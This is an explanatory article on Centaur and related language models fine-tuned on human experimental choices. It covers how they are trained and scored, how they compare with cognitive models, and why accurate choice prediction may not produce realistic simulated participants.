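# Language models fine-tuned on human choices as simulated experiment participants

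## What these models are and the two ways they are used

Much of experimental psychology relies on records of small choices, such as which of two slot machines a person played, which lottery they took, or whether they thought a word had been on a list. Since 2023, several research groups have trained large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on written versions of these records to predict what a participant will do next. The field's reference point is Centaur, which a team led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz at the German research centre Helmholtz Munich published in 2025. Researchers can use such a model to predict the choices of real people. They can also have the model make the choices itself and treat the resulting sequence as a synthetic participant, as if one person had produced it.

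### A trial written as text

A trial is one step of an experiment, in which the participant sees something, chooses, and may get feedback. In a two-armed bandit, a standard task for studying how people learn from reward, each trial is a choice between two slot machines with unknown payoffs. Psych-101, the dataset behind Centaur, stores each participant's session as plain English. The preprint *Centaur* (2024) prints a transcript from a simple version of the task, in which machine U pays varying amounts and machine P always pays zero. In the third game the participant tried U twice, lost two points and then one, retreated to P, went back to U once, lost four, and stayed with P from then on. A shorter record in the same format, with invented machines and payoffs, looks like this:

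```
Two slot machines, F and J, pay out different amounts.
Collect as many points as you can.
You press <<F>> and get 4 points.
You press <<J>> and get -1 points.
You press <<F>> and get 2 points.
You press <<
```

The double angle brackets mark the participant's choices. In the horizon task, a bandit game for studying exploration, the experimenter dictates the first four presses of every game, and those presses have no brackets in the transcripts.

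A language model can fill in the fourth choice, which is missing from the record above. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) formally describes a language model as a probability distribution p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) over the next token, given all the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word, and here it is a single letter. For this record, a model might assign a probability of 0.80 to F and 0.20 to J. These are its choice probabilities. When a response has several tokens, as when a participant types a remembered word, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

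Putting experiments into words lets one model handle bandits, lotteries and memory tests, but experiments that lose too much in the translation are left out of the data.

### The models and their older rivals

A base model has learned only to predict the next word in large collections of text. A post-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further, for instance to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on Psych-101. Only errors on the bracketed human choices counted during fine-tuning, so the model was trained to predict what people chose and not to reproduce the experimenter's instructions.

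Centaur is technically post-trained under these definitions, but its developers trained it to predict what people had done, including their mistakes, whereas chatbots are usually trained to give correct and helpful answers. This difference in target matters. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found that the usual kinds of post-training make models worse at predicting what people do.

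The older way to predict choices is a domain-specific cognitive model, a small model with a few interpretable parameters, written to explain behaviour in one kind of task. For several bandit tasks the Centaur team used a version of the Rescorla–Wagner model, a classic account of learning from reward. It keeps a running value V for each machine. After a payoff r, the value of the machine just played moves by a fraction α of the surprise:

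V ← V + α(r − V)

Suppose α = 0.3 and both machines start with a value of zero. In the record above, F's first reward of 4 raises its value to 1.2, and its later reward of 2 raises it to 1.44. J's reward of −1 lowers its value to −0.3. The model makes the probability of choosing each machine proportional to exp(V), where V is the machine's value, so the probability of choosing F is 0.85.

The version of the Rescorla–Wagner model in the *Centaur* preprint has six free parameters, including separate learning rates for payoffs above and below expectation, and weights for a tendency to repeat earlier choices. A psychologist can say what a fitted learning rate means, which nobody can do for a single weight in a network of 70 billion. But the model does not apply to one-off choices between two described lotteries. For those, the team had to use a different model based on prospect theory, an account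 of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities.

### Scoring a forecast

Both kinds of model end in choice probabilities, so one scale can score them both. The usual measure is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL. For each trial, take the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, take the natural logarithm and flip the sign. Then average over choices:

NLL = −(1/N) Σ ln p(choice made)

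Lower scores are better. If the model gave F a probability of 0.80 and J a probability of 0.20, the trial scores 0.22 when the person presses F and 1.61 when they press J. A choice the model gave a probability of 0.01 scores 4.61, so the measure heavily penalizes misplaced confidence.

Centaur's average NLL on people it had not been trained on is 0.44. Undoing the logarithm gives exp(−0.44) ≈ 0.64, the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the choices people made. For example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.46 on two trials would produce that score. This does not mean that the model is right 64 percent of the time, because NLL does not measure which option the model ranked first.

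Random guessing among k equally likely options scores ln k, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four. What a score means therefore depends on the number of options. Centaur scores 0.70 on a bandit with four machines, which is far better than guessing, but the same score on a task with two options would be no better than chance. Some tasks are also easy for any model to predict. In the balloon task, participants pump up a balloon for points and try to stop before it bursts, so the record is mostly repeated presses of the pump key, and even the cognitive model scores 0.09.

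No model can get to zero if people are partly random. Suppose a person presses F on a random 80 percent of trials. The best possible forecast is 0.80 for F every time, and it averages an NLL of 0.50. This limit is the noise ceiling, which Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, define as the best achievable prediction on a dataset once the irreducible randomness in people's responses is allowed for. (On the NLL scale, where lower is better, the ceiling is a floor.)

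The noise ceiling is hard to estimate in learning tasks. The natural method is to measure how much choices vary when the situation stays the same, but in a learning task every payoff changes the situation. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, the 2025 *Nature* paper on Centaur, Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to estimate the ceiling for only two experiments, and Centaur scored better than the estimate in both. Centaur's prompt includes what the participant did on earlier problems, which the standard estimate ignores. A published noise ceiling is therefore a limit only for models that use the same information as the estimate.

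### Predicting a choice and producing one

In one-step prediction, a real person has already completed the experiment. Suppose that on the fourth trial of the invented record, this person pressed J and won 6 points. The model had given J a probability of 0.20, so the trial adds 1.61 to the total before averaging. The person's actual choice and the 6 points then go into the record, and the model computes its probabilities for the fifth choice from that record, which does not include its poor forecast on trial four.

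Open-loop simulation has no such person in it. A random draw picks the fourth choice, and F comes up 80 percent of the time. A small program stands in for the slot machines and supplies a payoff. The sampled press and its payoff become the next line of the record, and the fifth choice depends on a line that no human wrote. After a few dozen trials nearly the whole history is the model's own. If the draws kept landing on F, the record would never show that J had started to pay well. (The term "open-loop" is this literature's usage. An engineer, seeing outputs return as inputs, might call the arrangement closed-loop.)

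*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a critical evaluation of Centaur, follows this procedure and distinguishes the two kinds of test, which it calls predictive and generative. It samples at temperature 1, which means drawing from the model's probabilities without adjusting them.

The two uses also need different measures. A simulated run has no true next choice to score, so NLL does not apply to it. Researchers instead compare summary statistics, such as the points earned or how often the player tries the less familiar machine, and check whether their distribution across simulated participants resembles the distribution across people. Binz and colleagues argue in the *Nature* paper that this is the much stronger test.

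Researchers already use simulation as a source of data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used Centaur to simulate 25 participants for each of fifty experiments, at about 96 trials apiece, and used the simulated choices to evaluate theories of human behaviour.

Public descriptions often don't distinguish between the two uses. *AI That Thinks Like Us*, a Helmholtz Munich press release, quotes Binz on a tool that predicts human behaviour in any situation that can be described in language, "like a virtual laboratory". But a laboratory needs participants who make choices, and a low NLL on recorded human choices is not direct evidence that a model can act as a participant.

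### Survey simulators

Besides the trial-by-trial models, a second family of models answers questionnaires. The usual method is persona prompting, in which the prompt states facts about a person, such as age, race and party, and the model answers as that person would. A set of answers obtained this way is called a silicon sample. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports extensive use of silicon samples in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing. Many studies that use silicon samples change only the prompt of an existing model, though some research groups have fine-tuned models on survey data.

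Argyle and colleagues coined the term. They used GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, and wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent in several large American surveys. They drew the backstories from real surveys because GPT-3's training text over-represents some kinds of people. A representative set of backstories corrects this imbalance, provided that the model gets the answers right for each kind of person.

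In one study, the researchers collected four words that GPT-3 generated to describe Democrats or Republicans. In another, they ended the backstory with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for and recorded the probability of each candidate's name, without sampling any text. They expected the overall distribution of answers to match the human one in a large enough sample, but did not claim that each individual's answers would match.

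Survey answers usually don't produce a payoff that changes the next question, so a simulated respondent has less opportunity to drift than a simulated gambler. The model can still produce the wrong mix of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes a post-trained model that correctly gave 70 percent for answer A and 30 percent for B when a single prompt asked for the whole distribution. When asked for one draw at a time, the model returned A in all 200 calls, so a survey built from those calls would have reported unanimous agreement.

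### From the first CENTaUR to its successors

The silicon-sample paper appeared as a preprint in September 2022 and in print the next year. In June 2023, *Turning large language models into cognitive models* (Binz and Schulz, 2023) introduced a first model, spelled CENTaUR, which was much simpler than its successor. Binz and Schulz fed descriptions of choice problems into LLaMA, an earlier Meta model. They left LLaMA itself unchanged and fitted a logistic regression from its last-layer activations to human choices.

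Researchers tested these models from the start both as predictors of human choices and as simulated participants. CENTaUR was trained on two tasks, gambles with stated odds and the horizon task, and it predicted choices on each better than the specialist model did. Binz and Schulz also had CENTaUR play the horizon task itself. Its average regret, the reward it gave up by not taking the best option, was 2.38, close to the human average of 2.33, while unmodified LLaMA's was 7.21.

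Centaur, first posted in October 2024 and published in *Nature* in July 2025, scaled the idea up to 160 experiments and more than 60,000 people. Its training made adjustments throughout the network instead of adding a layer on top. Oh and Gobet list three successors that draw on other kinds of data: behavioural science literature (Be.FM), social science surveys (Socrates) and social media (HumanLLM). In May 2026, Centaur's dataset grew into Psych-201, with 208,021 participants.

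Psych-101 does not link the same person's choices across different tasks, so a model trained on it cannot learn how someone's gambling relates to their generosity. To address this, *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) collected choices from 601 people, each assigned six of twelve tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

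Most of the evidence for these models concerns forecasts, but many of their proposed uses depend on simulation. Binz and colleagues suggest using Centaur to find out which experimental designs produce the largest effects, or how many participants a study needs, before recruiting anyone. Accurate forecasts of human choices may not be enough for this. Sampling a model's choices trial by trial would reproduce human behavior if its choice probabilities were right after every possible history. But human data can test those probabilities only after histories that people produced, and a model running on its own may produce different ones.

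## How well Centaur and its successors predict choices

Centaur does well at one-step prediction, as expected, because its developers trained it on that task. It is harder to establish how much of its lead comes from comparison with weak competing models, and how accurate it is on experiments unlike those in its training data.

### Building Centaur

Binz and colleagues assembled the Psych-101 dataset from 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. They used only experiments with public trial-by-trial data and wrote the text versions themselves, staying close to the original instructions. Each training example is one participant's entire session, up to about 32,768 tokens. The experiments include bandits, lotteries, memory tests, category learning (in one task, people learn which combinations of tarot cards predict rain) and tasks in which one choice determines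 the participant's next options.

The team kept Llama's 70 billion weights fixed during training. They stored each weight in four bits, which allows only sixteen levels but shrinks the network to about 35 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a single high-end processor.

All the learning happened in small additions called low-rank adapters. A layer of the network multiplies its input X by a large matrix of weights W. The adapter adds a second term to the layer's output Y:

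Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here α is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. If W has h rows and o columns, then L₁ has h rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and o columns. The rank r is 8 in Centaur. The product L₁L₂ has the same shape as W, but L₁ and L₂ together contain far fewer adjustable numbers. For a layer with 8,192 inputs and 8,192 outputs, W has 67 million weights and the adapter has 131,072. Across the whole network, the adapters add roughly 100 million parameters, an increase of 0.15 percent. The low rank also limits what fine-tuning can do, because each correction to a layer's output is computed from only eight numbers.

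Training adjusted the adapters to lower the NLL of only the bracketed human choices. The team made one pass through the data, which took about five days on one processor. Longer training led to overfitting, in which a model improves on its training data but gets worse on other data. During training, the model predicted each choice from the real human choices before it, not from its own earlier predictions.

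Many of the experiments are well known, so Llama's original training text might have contained their data. The team tested for memorised prompts on every type of experiment in Psych-101 and found no evidence of memorisation.

### New people, familiar experiments

For the main test, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 percent. Over 992,867 held-out choices, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, against 0.58 for unmodified Llama and 0.56 for the domain-specific cognitive models. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 0.64, 0.56 and 0.57, respectively. Fine-tuning on Psych-101 improved the score in every experiment. Versions of Llama fine-tuned for instructions, role-playing or reasoning predicted people's choices no better than Llama itself.

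The *Nature* paper reports that Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one experiment. The published scores, as Oh and Gobet reprint them, show two exceptions. The cognitive model scored 1.41 to Centaur's 1.44 on a grammar test and 0.36 to Centaur's 0.40 on the horizon task (lower is better).

Oh and Gobet also rescale the scores so that tasks with different numbers of options can be compared. For a task with k options, they compute (ln k − NLL) / ln k, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. The table gives the averages for the 34 experiments that have both a cognitive model and a fixed number of options.

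| Kind of task | Experiments | Cognitive models | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 8 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Multi-stage choices | 5 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Bandits | 12 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Memory | 4 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Category and cue learning | 3 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Miscellaneous | 2 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| All | 34 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Centaur's lead over cognitive models is small on bandit tasks and large on decision-making tasks, but some of the larger lead comes from weak comparison models. On choices13k, a large collection of choices between two lotteries, the cognitive model scored 0.66, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.69. On the gardening task, another two-option experiment, the cognitive model scored 0.91, which is worse than guessing, so it poorly represents what psychologists know about that task.

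The split also holds out only participants, who did the same experiments as the training participants, under the same instructions and often with the same stimuli. If an experiment offered everyone the same lotteries, Centaur's training data contained many other people's choices between them. A low NLL on this split shows that Centaur can predict another participant in an experiment it was trained on. This is useful for measuring how predictable people are, but it is little evidence that Centaur can predict choices in a new experiment.

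### Whether the cognitive models had a fair chance

To score a cognitive model, the team fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and used it for every held-out participant. Critics say this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists often fit such models to each person separately, because people differ in how fast they learn and how much they explore. Centaur has no parameters for individuals either, but its prompt contains everything the participant has done so far, so its predictions can adjust to that person.

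Averaging over people can make a model's predictions considerably worse. Suppose one participant picks the better machine 95 percent of the time and another 65 percent. A model with shared parameters that predicts 80 percent for both has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50, compared with 0.42 for a model that uses the correct rate for each person. The difference of 0.08 is more than half of the actual gap between Centaur and the cognitive models.

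The test was to predict the choices of new people, and fitting a model to a person requires some of that person's choices. Using parameters fitted jointly across people is therefore reasonable when nothing is known about a participant. By the middle of a session, however, Centaur's prompt contains dozens of the participant's choices. A cognitive model that re-estimates its parameters during the session would be a closer match, but the main comparison did not include one.

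The team's noise-ceiling analysis suggests that Centaur's lead over the cognitive models depended on the participant's history in at least two experiments. For choices13k and an experiment on choices between smaller, sooner and larger, later payments, the team had Centaur predict each response without the earlier ones in the prompt. It then did only about as well as the cognitive models, at roughly half of the estimated noise ceiling. Centaur may not have been using the history to pick up stable traits of each person, though. In the payments experiment, each offer depended on the previous answer, so the sequence itself carried information.

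In another experiment, participants chose between two products, each with a yes-or-no rating from four experts of differing reliability. In the main comparison, Centaur scored 0.06 and the cognitive model 0.19. Binz and colleagues later fitted parameters to each participant and developed a new model that weighs two simple rules, counting the positive ratings and trusting the most reliable expert. The new model scored 71.7 and Centaur 72.5 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters (lower is better). The improvement came from a better formula as well as individual fitting, and the parameters were tuned to the same choices used to score the model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. It does show that Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, had no advantage over a well-chosen formula on this task.

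### Unfamiliar experiments

The team ran three main tests of whether Centaur could predict behaviour in experiments outside Psych-101. Each test differed more from the training data than the one before, but none was wholly unrelated to it.

| Test | What was new | Related training data | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | The cover story | The same task with spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
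| Maggie's farm, a three-armed bandit | The number of options | Bandits with two options, and with more than three | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Law-school admission problems | Logical reasoning | A grammar test from the same study | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

In the two-step task, a first choice usually leads to one of two places but sometimes to the other, and a second choice there may earn a reward. The version in Psych-101 uses a story about spaceships and planets. The carpet version has the same structure, so the test mainly shows that Centaur's predictions did not depend on the wording of one story.

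Centaur's lead over the cognitive model was largest on Maggie's farm, but the cognitive model predicted choices poorly there. The team took that model's parameters from the horizon task, the most similar experiment in the training data, and they transferred badly. The model scored 0.98, close to the 1.10 expected from guessing among three options. Llama's score of 0.62 is the more informative comparison.

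The team had deliberately kept logical reasoning out of Psych-101, so the subject of the logic problems was new to Centaur. They offered no cognitive model for these problems because they saw no sensible way to build one from unrelated training data. The problems come from a 2021 study of how well people judge their own performance, and Oh and Gobet list a grammar test from the same study among the Psych-101 tasks. Centaur had therefore been trained on a closely related experiment.

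Six further experiments covered moral dilemmas, economic games, everyday behaviour, two learning tasks with natural images (one on categories and one on rewards) and a long sequential decision task. Centaur scored better than Llama on all six, although the difference on the sequential task was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Psych-201 made a much broader test possible. Binz and colleagues put out a public call for data, and researchers contributed transcripts of their own experiments. The dataset has 25,906,599 responses and about three and a half times as many participants as Psych-101. It covers more kinds of experiment, including many on language, and includes more children and more people from outside Western countries. It also records details about participants, such as age, nationality and questionnaire answers.

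On the Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training set, Centaur improved on ordinary Llama by an average Cohen's d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Psych-201 includes all nine of the *Nature* paper's transfer experiments, so some of this gain may repeat the earlier result. But those nine are among more than a hundred new datasets, so most of the evidence should be new.

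In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine earlier studies of how people read computer code. Participants had worked out what a program would print, filled in gaps or rated how readable a snippet was. Nothing in Psych-101 resembles these tasks. The team wrote each participant's session as a transcript in Centaur's format and compared Centaur's predictions with Llama's.

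Centaur's negative log-likelihood (NLL, where lower is better) was 1.63, compared with 1.85 for Llama (d = 0.17). Centaur did better than Llama in seven studies, about the same in one and slightly worse in one. Nearly half of the responses are readability ratings from a single study, so that study dominates the overall average. In the three studies where people often typed longer answers, both models had an NLL above 4, so neither could predict much of what people wrote.

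Lehmen and colleagues attribute Centaur's improvement both to better use of the code and task descriptions and to familiarity with the response format. Many of the answers were single characters, as in Psych-101, which gave Centaur an advantage unrelated to understanding how people read code. The weakest results came from two of the three studies on "atoms of confusion", small patterns of code that reliably mislead people. A model of human behaviour should be most valuable in these studies, because people often give the wrong answer where a model that was merely competent at reading code would predict the right one. In the third study, Centaur clearly beat Llama.

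### How much size matters

Centaur has 70 billion parameters, which makes it expensive to run. Binz and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter version, Minitaur, which predicted choices almost as well as Centaur in familiar experiments but transferred less reliably to new ones. In August 2026 Oh and Gobet published a more systematic study. They fine-tuned fourteen models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and separately varied model size, adapter rank and the amount of training data. Their main comparisons use eight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, because several of the others could not fit long sessions into their prompts.

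Model size made little difference to how well models predicted the choices of new participants in familiar experiments. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters matched Oh and Gobet's own run of Centaur with adapters of rank 8, as in Centaur, and a model of 0.6 billion parameters matched it with rank 32. Fine-tuning lowered the smallest Qwen model's average NLL from 0.731 to 0.528, and a fine-tuned model more than twenty times as large scored only 0.019 lower.

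More data of the same kind also brought diminishing returns. For the largest model, four successive doublings of the training set lowered NLL by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats (the unit of NLL when it is calculated with natural logarithms). Oh and Gobet kept all 160 experiments in every subset and varied only the number of participants, so these figures don't measure the value of adding new experiments.

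Oh and Gobet's scores look worse than those in the *Nature* paper. Centaur scores 0.524 in their study, against the published 0.44, mainly because the two studies average differently. The *Nature* paper averages over responses, which gives more weight to experiments with many choices, while Oh and Gobet average over 38 tasks and weight each equally. If one experiment had 90,000 choices and an NLL of 0.2, and another had 10,000 choices and an NLL of 1.0, the same predictions would average 0.28 over responses and 0.60 over experiments. A small model's 0.51 in Oh and Gobet's study therefore can't be compared directly with Centaur's 0.44 in the *Nature* paper.

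Their run of Centaur also came out slightly worse than the original, by an average of 0.024 per experiment and a median of 0.006. They attribute this to newer software and to the *Nature* paper combining some related experiments into one score. The small models appear to beat Centaur by less than that average difference, so it is safe to say only that they match it.

Model size mattered much more on unfamiliar experiments. The eight models, all with rank-16 adapters, fell within 0.028 nats of one another on Psych-101, but the gap between the best and worst was 0.244 nats on eighteen experiments from Psych-201 that none of them had trained on. A tenfold increase in size improved the fine-tuned Qwen models by 0.014 nats on Psych-101 and 0.104 on the new experiments. It improved the Llama models by 0.026 and 0.172, respectively.

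Fine-tuning also helped less reliably there. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best untuned one on Psych-101, but only three did on the new experiments. Fine-tuning sometimes made predictions worse. In the Stroop task, a classic test of attention, it raised the NLL of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.28 to 0.63. Six of the eight models also got significantly worse at school mathematics problems, whereas Binz and colleagues had found no decline in Centaur.

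Centaur was not clearly better than every smaller model. It averaged 0.82 on the eighteen new experiments, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 0.79. Nearly all of that difference comes from one task, in which people estimated the probability of an electric shock on a continuous scale. On the fifteen experiments with a fixed set of options, Centaur was 46 percent of the way from guessing to perfect prediction, and the Qwen model was 45 percent. The Qwen model has a fifth of Centaur's parameters, but the Qwen family is newer than Llama 3.1, so a better starting model may have made up for the smaller size.

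A researcher who wants to know how predictable people are in a familiar kind of bandit task can therefore use a model that runs on modest hardware. A larger model is worth the extra computing power for a new kind of experiment, but its score on Psych-101 is a poor predictor of how well it will do. This matters for simulation because researchers usually simulate experiments that nobody has run yet.

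The kind of human data also matters. Oh and Gobet tested two versions of Socrates, the model trained on social science surveys. They averaged 8.65 and 15.07 on Psych-101, far worse than guessing. The model probably gave almost no probability to any of the available responses, so the scores may reflect an unfamiliar format more than a failure to model human behavior. Still, training on a population's survey answers did not enable the model to predict one person's choices over the course of an experiment.

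### Post-training and personas

Most researchers who simulate participants use a post-trained assistant rather than Centaur or a base model, because it is easy to get and easy to instruct. Binz and colleagues used Psych-201 to test how post-training affects a model's ability to predict human responses. They compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions, scoring both on the responses of held-out participants.

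The base model predicted choices better than its post-trained counterpart in almost every comparison. The average difference was d = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects were small but appeared across model families and sizes. Putting the transcripts in the chat format that post-trained models normally use made the predictions even worse.

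One possible explanation is overconfidence. Suppose a base model gives two options probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and post-training sharpens them to 0.95 and 0.05. The NLL rises whenever people choose the second option, but accuracy stays the same because the model still ranks the first option higher. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that accuracy fell as well. Post-training had therefore changed which choices the models predicted, whatever its effect on their confidence.

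The losses were largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The paper suggests that base models model human language, including its mistakes, and that post-training for correct answers overwrites the shortcuts and biases in human reasoning. This explanation fits the pattern, but the study did not test it directly.

The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen. For instruction-following models it was d = 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period the base models got better at predicting people. The newest assistants have lost more of their base models' ability to predict people, though they don't necessarily predict people worse than older assistants did.

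Centaur's gain of 0.28 on unfamiliar tasks shows that further training need not have this effect when its target is what people actually chose.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether persona prompting improves a model's predictions of a particular person's choices. Before each transcript they placed a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results, where these were available. The interviews made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 to d = 0.02 for both base models and instruction-following models. This was also true in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

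The personas may have had little to add to the transcripts. After twenty trials, a participant's choices are probably a better guide to how that person plays a bandit than their age and nationality are. The test also concerned individuals, and a persona might still shift a model's answers towards a group's average. But the test doesn't support the idea that a list of personal facts turns a general model into a model of one person. Psych-101 contains few such facts, but Psych-201 pairs them with people's choices, so developers could train a model to use them.

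## When sampling from a predictor yields a realistic participant

To simulate participants exactly, a model must give the right choice probabilities after every possible history, and real models only approximate them. Errors that look negligible when predicting one choice can lead to large differences between whole simulated and human sessions.

### From single choices to whole sessions

Under the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each taken given everything before it. Suppose people press F on the first trial with probability 0.8, F pays out with probability 0.7, and people who have just been paid press F again with probability 0.9. The session "F, payout, F" then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. In general, write h for everything in the transcript before a choice, P for the human choice probabilities and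 Q for the task's feedback probabilities. The product runs over all trials:

P(session) = Π P(choice | h) × Q(feedback | h, choice)

An open-loop simulation uses the same Q, because the program that stands in for the slot machines pays out at the same rates. It replaces only P, using the model's choice probabilities, M, instead. If M equals P after every history, every possible session is as likely in the simulation as among people. Averages, learning curves and differences between participants would then match, apart from sampling noise.

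The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the simulation falls short of this. It is the average, over real human sessions, of ln P(session) − ln M(session). The feedback terms appear in both logarithms and cancel. If the model in the example gave the first press of F a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8, the payout rate of 0.7 would make no difference to the ratio of the two products. Only the choices remain:

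KL = Σ E[ln P(choice | h) − ln M(choice | h)]

Each term is the model's expected negative log-likelihood (NLL) on one trial minus the expected NLL of the true probabilities, which is the noise ceiling. The total is therefore the number of choices multiplied by the model's average excess over that ceiling. Because this average is over human histories, one-step prediction on real people measures the quality of a simulation, as long as the excess is known and the task's feedback works the same way in the simulation as in the human experiment.

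### How small the excess has to be

Pinsker's inequality limits how much two distributions can differ in the probability they give to any one event, such as "the participant switched machines within ten trials of the reversal". The largest such difference, called the total variation distance, is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence between the distributions.

An excess of 0.01 nats per choice adds up to a KL divergence of 1 over 100 trials, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.71 between human and simulated sessions. An excess of 0.001 nats allows a distance of up to 0.22. If a session is equally likely to be human or simulated, the best possible judge could identify which it is at most 85 percent of the time in the first case and 61 percent in the second. Average scores can also differ. In a task that awards up to one point per trial, a distance of 0.22 allows the mean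 score to be off by as much as 22 points out of 100.

The bound is a worst case, but ordinary errors can come close to it. Suppose people choose between two options at random and a model gives one of them a probability of 0.57. The excess is 0.01 nats per trial, and over 100 trials the total variation distance is about 0.52. A model could also have the same average excess if it were perfect on 99 trials and badly wrong on one critical trial, for example by giving switching a probability of 0.24 when 90 percent of people switch.

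By this standard, some differences that look unimportant on a leaderboard are large. Oh and Gobet's rerun of Centaur scored 0.024 nats per choice worse than the original, averaged across experiments. In a task with 100 choices, a gap of that size adds up to 2.4 nats per session, so the worse model's divergence from human behaviour is at least 2.4 nats. At that divergence, Pinsker's upper bound on total variation distance is above 1, so it doesn't limit how easily simulated sessions could be told apart from human ones.

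The excess is also hard to measure. An NLL of 0.44 could come from a nearly perfect model of people whose choices have a noise ceiling of 0.43, or from a poor model of people whose ceiling is 0.30. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) treats the excess as unknown for the same reason. The two published estimates of the ceiling can't be used to measure Centaur's excess, because Centaur scored better than both.

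One partial check does not need the ceiling. If a model's simulated sessions had the human distribution, its NLL on its own output, called its entropy, would equal its NLL on human data. Braverman and colleagues compared the two for language models writing text, reporting the exponential of each, which is roughly the number of plausible next words. For GPT-2, an OpenAI model, it was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on the model's own long passages. Newer models have the same problem. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that NLL stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of a human text, while entropy kept rising over the course of a generated one. On two of the three datasets, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

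Researchers could run this check on a model of human choices. A mismatch would prove that the model has some excess, but a very simple model shows that a match would prove little.

### A good predictor that cannot do the task

*The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017) simulates a learner on a 30-trial task with two options. One option pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these rates swap after trial 15. The paper then fits two crude models to the learner's choices. One tends to stay after a win and switch after a loss. The other ignores payoffs and repeats its previous choice with a fixed probability.

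The repetition model predicted the choices better because the learner, like many people, tended to repeat its choices. But when run on its own, the model could not follow the reversal at all. Palminteri and colleagues compare it to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, a rule that beats chance but cannot simulate a year of weather.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* uses a 100-trial version with the reversal after trial 50. If a participant starts on the first option and switches once, soon after the reversal, 98 of the 99 choices after the first repeat the previous choice, so the best-fitting probability of repeating is 98/99. The model's average NLL on those 99 choices is 0.056, against 0.69 for guessing.

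Now start the model on the first option and let it run. The probability that it is on that option at trial t is

½ × [1 + (97/99)^(t−1)]

This is 68 percent at trial 50 and 57 percent at trial 100. The curve slopes gently towards 50 percent with no drop at the reversal, whereas a group of people like the participant would go from 100 percent to zero shortly after it. The model does get the average number of switches right, at one per run, but the switches come at arbitrary times and 37 percent of runs have none.

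The repetition model's excess NLL over a perfect predictor explains why it fails to simulate realistic participants. Suppose every participant switches exactly once, with equal probability on each of the ten trials after the reversal. A perfect predictor would then have a total NLL of ln 10, or 2.3 nats per session, which is 0.023 per choice. The repetition model's NLL is 0.056 per choice. The difference of 0.033 per choice adds up to 3.3 nats per session, and only about 4 percent of the model's runs contain exactly one switch that falls within those ten trials.

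The repetition model also passes the entropy check, because its NLL on its own choices is 0.056 too. It is even well calibrated, since people repeat themselves 99 percent of the time when it gives repetition a probability of 99 percent. But the probability should be higher after a string of wins and much lower after a string of losses. The chain-rule argument requires the right probability after each history, not just on average across histories.

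More elaborate models can have the same weakness. Palminteri and colleagues also tested a model based on a weighted average of several recent choices. It predicted the learner's choices better than a standard model of learning from reward, but only the standard model matched the change in behaviour at the reversal. They recommend always simulating models as well as comparing their fit. In their survey of roughly 300 papers, up to 82 percent of the studies that used computational models had not done so.

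### Distinct people from one set of probabilities

A model trained on thousands of people gives a single set of probabilities for the next choice, but those probabilities depend on the simulated participant's earlier choices. Simulated participants therefore don't have to resemble an average person, as they all would if the model made each choice independently of the earlier ones.

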